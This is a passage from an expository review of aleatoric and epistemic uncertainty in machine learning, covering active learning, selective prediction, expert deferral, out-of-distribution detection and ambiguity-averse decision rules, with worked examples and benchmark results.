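For the next patient with scan B, the expected loss is 0.5, again with a loss of 1 per error. If the hospital labels more scans like B, it can remove 0.49 of that loss, and a single label removes 0.48. If it labels only scans like A, and these reveal nothing about B, it can remove none. For a patient with scan A, more scans would not help, but the gene test in the relapse example would cut the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.1. If the hospital chose what data to collect by epistemic score, a score of zero for A would lead it to skip the gene test, the most useful data it could buy for that patient.

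In practice nobody has unlimited data, so *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* recommends estimating how much a realistic number of new observations would reduce uncertainty, instead of focusing on the split between aleatoric and epistemic. A learner can't know the new labels before collecting them, so it has to simulate them from its own model, and often also has to approximate how retraining would change its predictions. Both approximations tend to get worse as it simulates more future observations.

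### A poor long-run estimate that still picks good data

If the average member entropy poorly estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, BALD estimates the reduction in uncertainty equally poorly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds large errors even for simple models that are guaranteed to converge to the truth with enough data.

BALD can misestimate how much uncertainty more data will remove. Suppose a learner considers every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely. It gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its total uncertainty about the next toss is 1 bit. The average entropy over all the possible biases is 0.72 bits, and the BALD score is the difference, 0.28 bits. If the coin is fair, unlimited tosses will not reduce the uncertainty about the next toss. If the coin always lands heads, they will reduce it by 1 bit. The BALD score is wrong in both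 cases, and the plain entropy of the initial prediction is exactly right in the second.

Even where there is little noise, entropy may not be a better guide than BALD to which data to collect. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, but BALD led to more accurate models.

The proposed explanation is that BALD is a better estimate of how much the next observation will reveal about the parameters than of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. For the coin, its estimate for the next observation is exact. One toss provides 0.28 bits of information about the bias whether the coin is fair or always lands heads. Active learning collects labels a few at a time, so the short-run gain matters more than the eventual one. The paper checks this explanation on two simple models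 and doesn't claim that it always holds. If it is correct, BALD's success is not evidence that its score measures epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense, which is the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove.

### How epistemic scores compare with simpler rules

Epistemic scores do less well in more recent benchmarks. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on two tabular datasets and CIFAR-10. Hüllermeier, a long-standing advocate of the distinction, is a co-author. Each run started with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen examples and added 1,000 more in each of nine or ten rounds.

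On tabular data, no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most didn't even beat the same network trained on randomly chosen examples. When the researchers changed only the score used to choose examples, total uncertainty consistently beat epistemic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did best, but mainly because they are better predictors. Even when trained on randomly chosen examples, they matched the ordinary network with margin sampling. Total uncertainty again did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, but the difference was smaller.

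Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where labels are useful. They also allow that the epistemic estimates may have been too poor to help. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) test both ideas in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* by replacing the estimates with values close to the truth. They used images that several people had labelled and treated the distribution of labels for each image as the true probabilities. They then used these probabilities to calculate the current model's regret on every unlabelled image. This regret is what BALD tries to estimate when the loss is logarithmic.

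Choosing labels by this true regret worked badly on seven sets of images from fields such as microscopy. When the network trained on one label per image, this method did worse than random selection in every run on six of the seven sets. When the network trained on the full spread of labels, the method's average accuracy stayed within 3% of that of random selection. Ordinary scores from the same network, such as entropy, margin and estimated epistemic uncertainty, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

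The results were better on APPA-REAL, where the task is to estimate how old a person looks in a photograph. These are the average errors, in years, for three of the 14 methods:

| Rule for choosing labels | Ensemble | Dropout sampling | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.32 | 6.33 | 6.30 |
| Estimated epistemic uncertainty | 6.09 | 6.13 | 6.22 |
| Estimated total uncertainty | 6.14 | 6.14 | 6.17 |
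| True regret | 6.12 | 6.15 | 6.15 |
| True aleatoric uncertainty | 6.77 | 6.81 | 6.87 |

True regret beat random selection for all 14 methods, but for ten of them the method's own epistemic or total estimate did better still.

Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty therefore wouldn't be enough to make it a good acquisition score. Regret measures how wrong the model is about one input, while a label is useful if it improves predictions for many. The best score for buying a single label is the expected error reduction,

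$$R(D)-\mathbb{E}_y\big[R(D\cup\{(x,y)\})\big],$$

where $R(D)$ is the average loss, over the whole population, of a model trained on $D$. A strange image can have a large regret and still teach the model nothing about any other image.

The last row of the table suggests that noise itself is not a useful signal. Choosing data by true aleatoric uncertainty was worse than random selection for all 14 methods on APPA-REAL. It was also worse on all seven image sets when the network trained on one label per image. The entropy of an ordinary network's prediction reflects epistemic uncertainty as well as noise, and it is probably useful because of the epistemic part.

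Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, report a much better result for true epistemic uncertainty. They trained image generators whose probabilities they could calculate exactly, so they had realistic images with known true label probabilities. Choosing images by the exact gap between these probabilities and the model's own improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by entropy. It also needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy.

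Their score is the same quantity as the true regret under logarithmic loss, so the two studies disagree about how useful it is. One difference is that the generated images contain little noise, with a best possible error rate of about 4%, so avoiding noisy images may explain only part of the gain. The exact score also finds images on which the model is confidently wrong, which a real learner couldn't identify without knowing the answers. The result shows how much a perfect score can achieve in one artificial setting, but not that estimated epistemic scores perform nearly as well.

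### Forecasting the benefit directly

Frey (2026), in *When, Where, How*, tested a rule that forecasts the effect of each label without a distribution over parameters. The model is a large network already trained on many synthetic tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input, so adding a label requires no retraining. Frey's method adds each candidate row with each possible label in turn and records how the predictions for the target rows change. It then combines these changes into an EPIG score, weighting each change by the model's probability for that label.

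On 20 datasets with budgets of up to 100 labels, this method produced the best final models on average. Frey measured an average Cohen's kappa (accuracy corrected for chance agreement) of 0.578, compared with 0.563 for margin sampling and 0.536 for random selection. The advantage over margin sampling is small, and the method had extra information, because it uses the target rows (without their labels) and margin sampling doesn't. A simpler rule, which finds the target rows with the smallest margins and labels their nearest neighbours, reached 0.570 with about an eighth of the computation. The difference between this rule and the first method was not statistically significant.

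For roughly the first 40 labels, a rule that selected varied examples did better than both. Frey attributes this to the model's early predictions, which contain too little information to forecast a label's effect. BALD and other epistemic scores rely on the same model, so they should have the same problem.

### When label noise makes the separation pay

Whether data collection needs the separation depends less on the amount of noise than on how much the noise varies between inputs. Suppose an expert mislabels 20% of all scans at random, and each ensemble member is otherwise sure of every diagnosis. Every member then has an entropy of 0.72 bits on every scan. BALD subtracts this constant from the total entropy, which doesn't change the ranking, so ranking by either score selects the same scans for labeling despite the high error rate.

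*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) compared margin sampling with random selection on three two-class datasets, using logistic regression and up to 120 labels. With clean labels, margin sampling improved average accuracy (weighted equally between the classes) by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points. The researchers then corrupted up to 30% of the labels, either at random or mainly on the hard cases. The average advantage never fell below zero. On one dataset, noise on hard cases reduced the advantage more than random noise did at six of the eight noise levels, but this didn't happen on the other two datasets. The study shows that a rule based on total uncertainty can tolerate a lot of label noise, but not whether an epistemic score would have done better, because it didn't test one.

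The separation should help when some inputs are much noisier than others and common enough to use up the labelling budget. The model's uncertainty estimates must also already reflect that noise. If the model has been trained on few scans like A, it can't distinguish random labels from labels that follow a pattern it hasn't learned, and some of those scans have to be labelled to find out. Many benchmarks don't meet the first condition. CIFAR-10, for example, consists of images that people can usually identify, which Hofman and colleagues suggest is why total and epistemic scores differed so little there. A hospital whose archive includes many blurred scans would have more reason to use BALD or EPIG than the benchmark results suggest.

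To choose data, a learner needs to forecast how much each possible observation would improve its later decisions. The predictive distribution for each input can't provide this forecast, because it is the same for A and B. An epistemic score is a rough forecast, and it works best when the only data available are more labels of the same kind, collected one at a time, for inputs that resemble the future cases. A learner that can simulate how an observation would change its predictions, as Frey's method does, doesn't need to calculate an epistemic score. In principle, it can also compare a label with a gene test, which can't be done by splitting the current uncertainty into two parts.

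## Does declining to predict, or detecting unfamiliar inputs, need the separation?

A model often has to handle a case before more data can be collected, but it may still be able to decline to predict. In Gal's example, a diagnostic system warns a physician that its prediction is a guess. The physician could then ignore the prediction, send the scan to a specialist, or check whether the system can read that kind of scan at all. Researchers often treat these responses as a single use of epistemic uncertainty, but the best rule for each depends on something different.

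### Discarding a case at a fixed cost

Selective prediction lets a model decline to predict on inputs where its uncertainty is too high. Suppose the model has to name a class, an error has a loss of 1, and declining has a loss of $c$ whatever the input. If the model answers, it should name the most probable class, and its expected loss is the probability that this class is wrong. It should therefore decline when

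$$1-\max_y p(y\mid x)>c.$$

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. With two classes, the model answers only if the probability of class 1 is below $c$ or above $1-c$. If declining has a loss of $c = 0.3$, the model declines whenever the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Inputs A and B both have a probability of 0.5, so the model should decline both, because answering either one has an expected loss of 0.5.

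The one-decision proof also covers Chow's rule, which adds declining as an extra action. Declining has a loss of 0.3 whichever ensemble member is right, so the disagreement between members drops out of the calculation as before. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, note that the classical rule assumes the true probabilities are known, which leaves only aleatoric uncertainty. A model that has learned from limited data has to use its predictive distribution instead, so the same formula then depends on total uncertainty.

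The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, a model should answer both when the probability of class 1 is 0.88 and when it is 0.96. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to train classifiers that can decline to predict without estimating class probabilities.

Sometimes the number of cases to discard is fixed instead of the penalty for discarding one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* proves that it is then best to keep the cases with the lowest expected loss. If three cases have expected losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, keeping the two lowest gives an average loss of 0.2, while keeping the two highest gives 0.4. A model's total uncertainty is its own estimate of its expected loss, as long as the uncertainty measure matches the loss. Entropy, for example, doesn't match the error rate. Class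 probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit and a 0.5 chance of error, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a higher entropy, 1.37 bits, but only a 0.4 chance of error. Someone who wants to avoid errors should discard the first case before the second, but ranking by entropy would discard the second first.

Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone can be even worse. If one member gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.75, the averaged prediction has a 0.13 chance of error and 0.11 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Under this ranking, the case would be discarded before input A, where the model is wrong half the time. Researchers still often judge epistemic measures by how well they work for choosing cases to discard, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* calls "somewhat questionable".

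Hofman and colleagues compared many methods at this task on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They mostly used total uncertainty to choose which images to discard. A single ordinary network was hard to beat, and evidential methods did worse than it. The methods that did beat it represented epistemic uncertainty in different ways, which suggests that the quality of the ensemble mattered more than the representation.

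### Handing a case to an expert

Now suppose the model can pass a case to an expert at a penalty of 0.3, and the expert knows which ensemble member is right. The expert will be wrong about B 1% of the time but can only guess about A.

| Expected loss | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model declines at a fixed cost of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expert answers, for a fee of 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.31 |

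If the model cannot decline for a fixed penalty, it should hand over B and answer A itself. But a rule that uses only the predictive distribution has to treat A and B alike. If the two inputs are equally common, the average loss is 0.5 when the model hands over neither, 0.555 when it hands over both, and 0.405 when it hands over only B.

Franc and Paplham derive a general rule for this kind of problem. They score a model that answers by its regret and give declining a fixed cost $\delta$. Write $T(x)$ for the model's expected loss and $A(x)$ for the loss it would expect if it knew the true parameters. The model should decline when

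$$E(x)=T(x)-A(x)>\delta.$$

The expert leads to the same rule. Handing over the case has an expected loss of $\delta+A(x)$, and answering has an expected loss of $T(x)$. When the loss is 1 per error, the difference is

$$E(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]-\max_y p(y\mid x).$$

This is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for A and 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 for B. It is the same value of information that determines whether a label is worth buying. Under logarithmic loss, $E(x)$ is the mutual information, and under squared error it is the variance of the members' means. Franc and Paplham therefore justify the two standard epistemic measures in terms of a decision.

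They tested the epistemic rule on artificial data from cubic curves, with noise that grows from left to right. Over 3,000 trials, it had lower average regret than rules based on total uncertainty or estimated noise, at every training set size. With few training examples, the rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. With many examples, that rule mostly discarded noisy inputs on which even an ideal predictor would have done badly. The result is a check of the theory more than evidence about deep learning, because the test measured regret, which the epistemic rule minimises by design, and the learner knew the noise level and could calculate its posterior exactly.

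### Learning what the expert gets wrong

Critics of the separation can reply that the model only needs an estimate of how often the expert is wrong. If the hospital has records of the expert's past answers, it can train a second model to predict the probability $e(x)$ that the expert will err on input $x$. Handing over the case then has an expected loss of $0.3+e(x)$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the loss from declining varies between inputs, so the hospital can use $0.3+e(x)$ as that loss. It is 0.8 for A and 0.31 for B, and the rule gives the right choice for both without splitting the model's uncertainty.

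This may not take many records. An expert who was only guessing would have about a 0.1% chance of diagnosing ten out of ten patients correctly with scan B.

Learning the expert's error rate also works when the epistemic score doesn't indicate whether an expert would do better. In the relapse example, an expert who sees the gene test has an error rate of 0.1 and a total expected loss of 0.4 including the fee, compared with 0.5 for the model. The hospital should therefore pay the fee, even though the epistemic score is zero. On scan B, an expert might be no more accurate than the ensemble. The expert's error rate would then be 0.5 and the total expected loss 0.8, so the case should stay with the model despite its high epistemic score.

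An epistemic score is more useful where no records exist, for example when a hospital has just introduced the system or a kind of scan is new. The model then has no data to learn $e(x)$ from, and its own disagreement may be the best available clue that the expert could do better. This clue is reasonable only if the expert is likely to know what the model has failed to learn.

### Why disagreement was expected to reveal unfamiliar inputs

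An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on, such as a photograph of a dog given to a tumour classifier. Epistemic uncertainty seems a natural way to find such inputs, because training makes the members of an ensemble agree where there are many examples and leaves them freer to differ elsewhere. Early tests by Depeweg and colleagues and by Kendall and Gal largely fitted this expectation. Noise in the labels of familiar inputs should not make the members disagree.

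But an ensemble's disagreement is about labels, and its members can all agree on the label of an unfamiliar input. Suppose five networks have all learned that large bright areas mean a tumour. Given a photograph of snow, each may predict a tumour with a probability of 0.99. The epistemic uncertainty is then zero, and the total uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. Sometimes the agreement is correct, as when a scan from a new machine shows an obvious tumour. The members may also disagree about an ordinary scan if it lies near the boundary between two classes.

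Paplhám and colleagues state what the ideal score would be. If $p_{\text{id}}$ is the probability density of familiar inputs and $p_{\text{ood}}$ that of unfamiliar ones, it is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}.$$

If a kind of image makes up 20% of the unfamiliar inputs and 1% of the familiar ones, the ratio of the two shares is 20. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, flagging the inputs with the highest ratios catches the most unfamiliar inputs for any given rate of false alarms. The ratio doesn't depend on labels or a loss function, and more training data would reduce the model's epistemic uncertainty without changing the ratio. But the ratio is hard to calculate because engineers rarely know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

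Epistemic scores can still work well in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* reports tests of ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, with three other image sets as the unfamiliar inputs. An unfamiliar image had higher mutual information than a CIFAR-10 image in about 86% to 87% of random pairs, where chance would give 50%. Mutual information did better than two other epistemic measures, but the comparison did not include total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues found that the epistemic scores of ensembles clearly beat a single network at recognising images very different from ImageNet. That comparison changed the predictor as well as the score, so it doesn't show that an ensemble's epistemic part works better than its total.

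### How much M networks can add

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that neither kind of uncertainty can do this job reliably. Part of their argument is a bound on the entropy of an ensemble. If $M$ equally weighted members give outcome $y$ the probabilities $p_m(y)$, the average $\bar p(y)$ can't exceed the largest of them. It also can't be less than the largest divided by $M$, because the other members' probabilities are never negative:

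$$\frac{1}{M}\max_m p_m(y)\;\le\;\bar p(y)\;\le\;\max_m p_m(y).$$

Taking minus the logarithm and averaging over the outcomes gives

$$L\;\le\;H[\bar p]\;\le\;L+\log M,\qquad L=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\bar p}\big[\log\max_m p_m(y)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the average loss if the forecaster could use, for each outcome, the member that gave that outcome the highest probability. Combining the members can add at most $\log M$ to $L$, or 1 bit for two members and 2.32 bits for five. Input A's entropy is at the lower limit, since it and $L$ are both 1 bit. Input B's entropy is close to the upper limit, at 1 bit with an $L$ of 0.01 bits.

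Aldomà and colleagues conclude that epistemic scores saturate, so inputs that differ in how unfamiliar they are can receive similar scores. They are right that the scores are bounded. The mutual information of a five-member ensemble can't exceed 2.32 bits, which it reaches only if each member puts all its probability on a different class. With two classes it can't exceed 1 bit, however many members there are. But the bound probably isn't the main obstacle, because a detector only needs to give unfamiliar inputs higher scores than familiar ones. The more serious problem, which Aldomà and colleagues also describe, is that an ensemble measures disagreement only among the hypotheses it contains. If they all confidently predict the same wrong class, the score is low.

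### The CIFAR-10 and house-number test

Aldomà and colleagues trained an ensemble of five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested it on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 images, and the epistemic scores of the house numbers were not systematically higher. A threshold strict enough to remove most of the house numbers would also remove many CIFAR-10 images. Detection was even worse when the unfamiliar inputs were CIFAR-10 images with added noise.

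The researchers then discarded images in order of each score and measured accuracy on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty gave the worst results, while aleatoric uncertainty and the probability of the most likely class both did better. Aldomà and colleagues note that other work, including a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, has also found aleatoric scores better than epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

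However, their own ranking test mixes two tasks. Each network was right on only about 68% of CIFAR-10 images, so mistakes on familiar images make up about 26% of the whole test set. The house numbers, which fit none of the ten classes, make up another 20%. More than half of the errors were therefore ordinary mistakes, which Chow's rule would detect using total uncertainty. An aleatoric score could score best on this test without being any better at detecting house numbers.

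Epistemic scores also look better with stronger networks. Paplhám and colleagues' ensembles classified 96% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ensembles' epistemic scores were higher for an image from a very different dataset than for a CIFAR-10 image in 93% of pairs, averaged over four such datasets, including SVHN. The failure that Aldomà and colleagues found therefore doesn't apply to ensembles in general.

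### Modelling the inputs too

Aldomà and colleagues propose adding a third kind of uncertainty, which they call domain uncertainty, about whether the input belongs to the population the model learned from. A second model would estimate the density of the inputs, and the system would combine it with the classifier:

$$p(x,y\mid D)=p(x\mid D)\,p(y\mid x,D).$$

This is a joint distribution over one input and its label, unlike the joint predictive distributions over several outcomes that matter for shared faults and exploration. When Aldomà and colleagues multiplied the classifier's confidence by the true input density, the ranking of the test images improved substantially. But no deployed system has access to the true density, so the result is only an upper limit on what the proposal could achieve.

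Aldomà and colleagues discuss two objections. One is that estimating the density of images is very hard. Deep generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. They tend to assign higher probabilities to simple images, whatever the images show. Some researchers correct for this by dividing an image's probability by its probability under a background model, which brings the score closer to the ideal ratio. Others avoid densities and measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal features. Aldomà and colleagues accept that the difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power.

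The other objection is that the combined number hides the source of the problem. Suppose one input has a relative density of 0.2 and a most likely class with a probability of 0.9, while another has a density of 0.36 and a probability of 0.5. Both products are 0.18, although a user should check the first input and might need an expert for the second. Keeping the two numbers separate preserves this difference, and engineers can use the density to filter inputs before the classifier runs.

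Paplhám and colleagues tested DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty), which does something similar with a single network. It estimates how densely the training examples fill the region of the network's internal feature space where an input falls. DDU ranked images from very different datasets above CIFAR-10 images in 93.5% of pairs, slightly more than the five-network ensemble did.

Another of their tests suggests how much information can be missing from label uncertainty. They gave networks that estimate people's ages a set of drawings, dolls, statues and animals. The networks' epistemic scores ranked these above photographs of real people in only 48% to 68% of pairs, while a simple classifier using the networks' internal features did so in 98%. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on examples of both kinds. It also relied partly on the style of the source, since it also recognised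 real faces from the same web collection in 94% of pairs. Even so, the features contained far more information about the strange images than the uncertainty scores did.

### Testing epistemic scores by regret

Paplhám and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether epistemic scores identify the inputs with high regret, as the rule of Franc and Paplham requires. As in their active-learning tests, they used the spread of people's labels as the true probabilities. The labels came from CIFAR-10H, for which about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 90% of the people label an image "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the model's regret is 0.42 bits under logarithmic loss. If the model only has to name the most likely class, its regret is zero, because it also picks "cat".

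The researchers ranked the images by each method's epistemic score, discarded the highest-scoring ones, and averaged the true regret over the rest. They did this for every possible share of images kept, then rescaled the result so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. They compared 14 methods, and used the same trained networks for detecting unfamiliar images and for ordinary selective prediction. For active learning, they trained new networks on the labels selected by each method.

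The table shows the ranks of five of the methods. All columns use epistemic scores, and the last two also use logarithmic loss. SWAG averages over network weights collected late in training, and SNGP replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

| Method | Unfamiliar images (CIFAR-100) | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
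| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| SNGP | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Across the 14 methods, the ranking by regret correlated at only 0.18 with the ranking by detection of CIFAR-100 images, 0.04 with the ranking by detection of more distant images, and 0.18 with the ranking in active learning. Fourteen methods are too few for precise correlations, but regret rankings from different training runs correlated at 0.93, so random variation in training explains little of the disagreement. On the age-estimation task, the regret ranking agreed better with the detection rankings, at 0.64 for the drawings and dolls and 0.47 for more distant images.

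The evidential network ranks first on a test that measures how well a method orders its own regret, not how large that regret is. Before rescaling, it had the worst result of all 14 methods, about six times that of the ensemble. It was also right on only 90% of images, compared with 96% for the ensemble. A hospital choosing between the two would probably prefer the ensemble. The ranking also depends on the loss, and under the Brier score the evidential network falls to thirteenth.

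The tasks can disagree even when the estimates are perfect. Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem in which they knew the true curve, the noise and the density of the inputs, and selected the 20% of inputs with the highest ideal score for each task. The inputs chosen for selective prediction were in the noisiest region, those for regret were where the fitted curve was wrong, and those for detection were where there were few training examples. Of all the inputs chosen for either selective prediction or regret, only 26% were chosen for both. Almost none of the inputs chosen for selective prediction were also chosen for detection.

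### Does splitting the score help in practice?

On CIFAR-10H, the rankings for selective prediction and regret had a correlation of 0.96, although the two tasks have different ideal scores. The rankings were similar because these networks nearly always had high regret on the images where they had high expected loss.

The best case to discard may not be the best one to refer to an expert. Suppose people are evenly split between "cat" and "dog" on one image and the model predicts the same split, so its expected logarithmic loss is 1 bit and its regret is zero. On a second image, everyone sees a cat but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so its expected loss is 0.86 bits, all of it regret. Someone who incurs a fixed penalty for each discarded case should discard the first image before the second, because its expected loss is higher, but someone with access to an expert should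 refer the second, because a better prediction could reduce its loss.

A user may also want to limit both the average loss and the average regret on the cases the model keeps. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score is then a weighted sum,

$$(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1,$$

where $A$ and $E$ are now the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret. At $\lambda=\tfrac12$ the ranking is by total uncertainty and at $\lambda=1$ it is by regret alone. For the two images, the order changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.54. This is a clear theoretical case for separate estimates, since no single number gives the right order for every $\lambda$.

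Current estimates provide little of this benefit. On CIFAR-10H under logarithmic loss, 13 of the 14 methods ranked regret better with their aleatoric estimate than with their epistemic one, although in theory the epistemic estimate is the right score. The gap was usually small, 0.450 compared with 0.478 for the ensemble. When the model only had to predict the most likely class, the ensemble scored 0.347 with its epistemic estimate and 0.066 with its total uncertainty. This epistemic estimate is zero whenever all five networks predict the same class, so it can't identify errors they share.

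CIFAR-10H is an easy test for total uncertainty, because the images that people find ambiguous are mostly the ones where the networks' probabilities are furthest off. Separate estimates should help more where noise and regret occur on different images. Paplhám and colleagues found this pattern in two of the image sets they tested. On those two sets, the best weighted sum of a typical method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate, even though the researchers chose the weights using the test images. A hospital that can record its experts' errors can therefore use those records to decide more directly which scans to send them.

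## Should a cautious decision-maker treat ignorance differently from chance?

Expected loss treats a probability of 0.5 the same way whether it comes from a fair coin or from ignorance. Many people instead prefer known odds to unknown ones, and some statisticians and engineers think they are right to. If they are right, inputs A and B can require different actions even in a single decision with no chance to learn more first, where the earlier proof showed that the separation makes no difference to minimizing expected loss.

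### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known examples come from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In one, he imagined two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player wins $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has the winning colour. Most people preferred the first urn whether the winning colour was red or black.

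No single probability for the second urn can explain both choices. The first choice implies that red has a probability below 0.5 in the second urn, and the second choice implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Ellsberg called such situations ambiguous, and economists now call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

In another example, a single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

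| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people preferred to bet on red rather than black, but preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". These choices break the sure-thing principle in Savage's theory, under which adding the same winning colour to both bets can't reverse a preference. Ellsberg tried the examples on leading theorists. Savage was among those who broke the principle and stood by their choices after thinking them over.

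Ellsberg proposed that people value a bet at

$$\rho\times\text{best estimate}+(1-\rho)\times\text{worst case},$$

where $\rho$ is their confidence in the estimate. If $\rho$ is 1/4 and the best estimate is equal numbers of black and yellow balls, black is worth only 1/12 of the prize and red is worth 1/3. "Red or yellow" is worth 5/12 and "black or yellow" 2/3, so the rule gives both of the common choices. People who follow it don't expect the worst, but they act as if it were somewhat likelier than they think it is.

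### Can one distribution express ignorance?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that probabilities represent a lack of knowledge poorly. Someone who holds a set of possible answers can become less certain by adding another, without changing their view of the rest, but probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. Spreading the probability evenly, the usual way to represent complete ignorance, gives the same distribution as a fair coin or die.

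An even spread also depends on what the person measures. Suppose someone knows only that the side of a cube is between 1 and 2 metres long. If all lengths are equally likely, there is a 0.5 chance that the side is below 1.5 metres and therefore that the volume is below 3.375 cubic metres. But the person knows just as little about the volume, which lies between 1 and 8 cubic metres. If all volumes are equally likely, the chance that the volume is below 3.375 cubic metres is only about 0.34.

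The risk analyst Scott Ferson raises a similar problem in *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Kaizer, 2020), an email discussion among specialists. Suppose engineers know only that two quantities each lie between 0 and 1. A common kind of simulation draws both values evenly and independently, which gives a 2% chance that their sum exceeds 1.8. But the engineers know only that the sum lies between 0 and 2. Ferson sees an "emerging consensus" in engineering that epistemic uncertainty may need a method other than probability, but adds that even committed Bayesians, who use probabilities for both kinds of uncertainty, distinguish between them.

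Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, make the same case for neural networks. They want a model to start from ignorance and use its training data only to reduce that ignorance. For example, putting the chance of drawing the ace of spades at 1/52 assumes that the deck is complete. They call for "second-order uncertainty measures", by which they mainly mean sets and intervals of probabilities rather than the weighted distribution that an ordinary ensemble provides. One version, the random set, can give a probability of 0.6 to "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two.

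### Credal sets, probability boxes and the worst case

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone considers possible, without weighting them. For input A, it contains only a probability of 0.5. For input B, it might contain the two members' forecasts, or every probability from 0.01 to 0.99. A probability box, or p-box, is a simple credal set for numerical outcomes. It gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the outcome falls below each value. For example, the bounds might be 0.4 and 0.7 for the chance that a delivery takes less than 30 minutes.

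Without weights, a decision-maker can't average over the set $C$. A common alternative is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case:

$$\min_a\max_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\ell(a,y)\big].$$

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in 1989. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and declining to predict has a loss of 0.6.

| Expected loss | A, average | A, worst case | B, average | B, worst case |
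|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict class 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Predict a class by tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decline | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Someone who minimises average loss should predict for both inputs. Someone who wants the best worst case, and whose predictions must name a definite class, should predict for A and decline for B. Under Ellsberg's compromise, they should also decline for B if $\rho$ is below about 0.8. Anyone who accepts either of the last two rules must therefore be able to tell A from B, which they can't do from the predictive distribution.

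However, the difference disappears if the model can answer at random. A coin toss picks the wrong class half the time whichever member is right, so B's worst case falls to 0.5 and predicting is again better than declining. The worst-case rule doesn't forbid this, although a doctor may have other good reasons not to diagnose patients by tossing a coin.

### The Bayesian replies

Bayesians can accept that one probability for one outcome doesn't distinguish ignorance from chance, and still draw the distinction with a distribution over a coin's bias or a joint predictive distribution for several tosses. The cube example is harder for them to answer, because an even spread over biases is no more neutral than an even spread over lengths. Manchingal and colleagues say that even Jeffreys' prior, a standard starting distribution for Bayesian analysis, depends on how the analyst expresses the unknown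 quantity. This is a mistake, since Harold Jeffreys designed the prior to avoid that problem. But a prior that avoids it can still poorly describe what someone knows.

Bayesians also object that worst-case rules lead to incoherent choices. Before the coin toss for input B, the plan to announce whichever class comes up has a worst case of 0.5. If the coin lands on class 1, announcing class 1 has a worst case of 0.99, so under the same rule the decision-maker should decline, even though the toss gave no information about the patient. Someone who reapplies the rule after the toss always ends up with a loss of 0.6, even though the original plan had a loss of 0.5.

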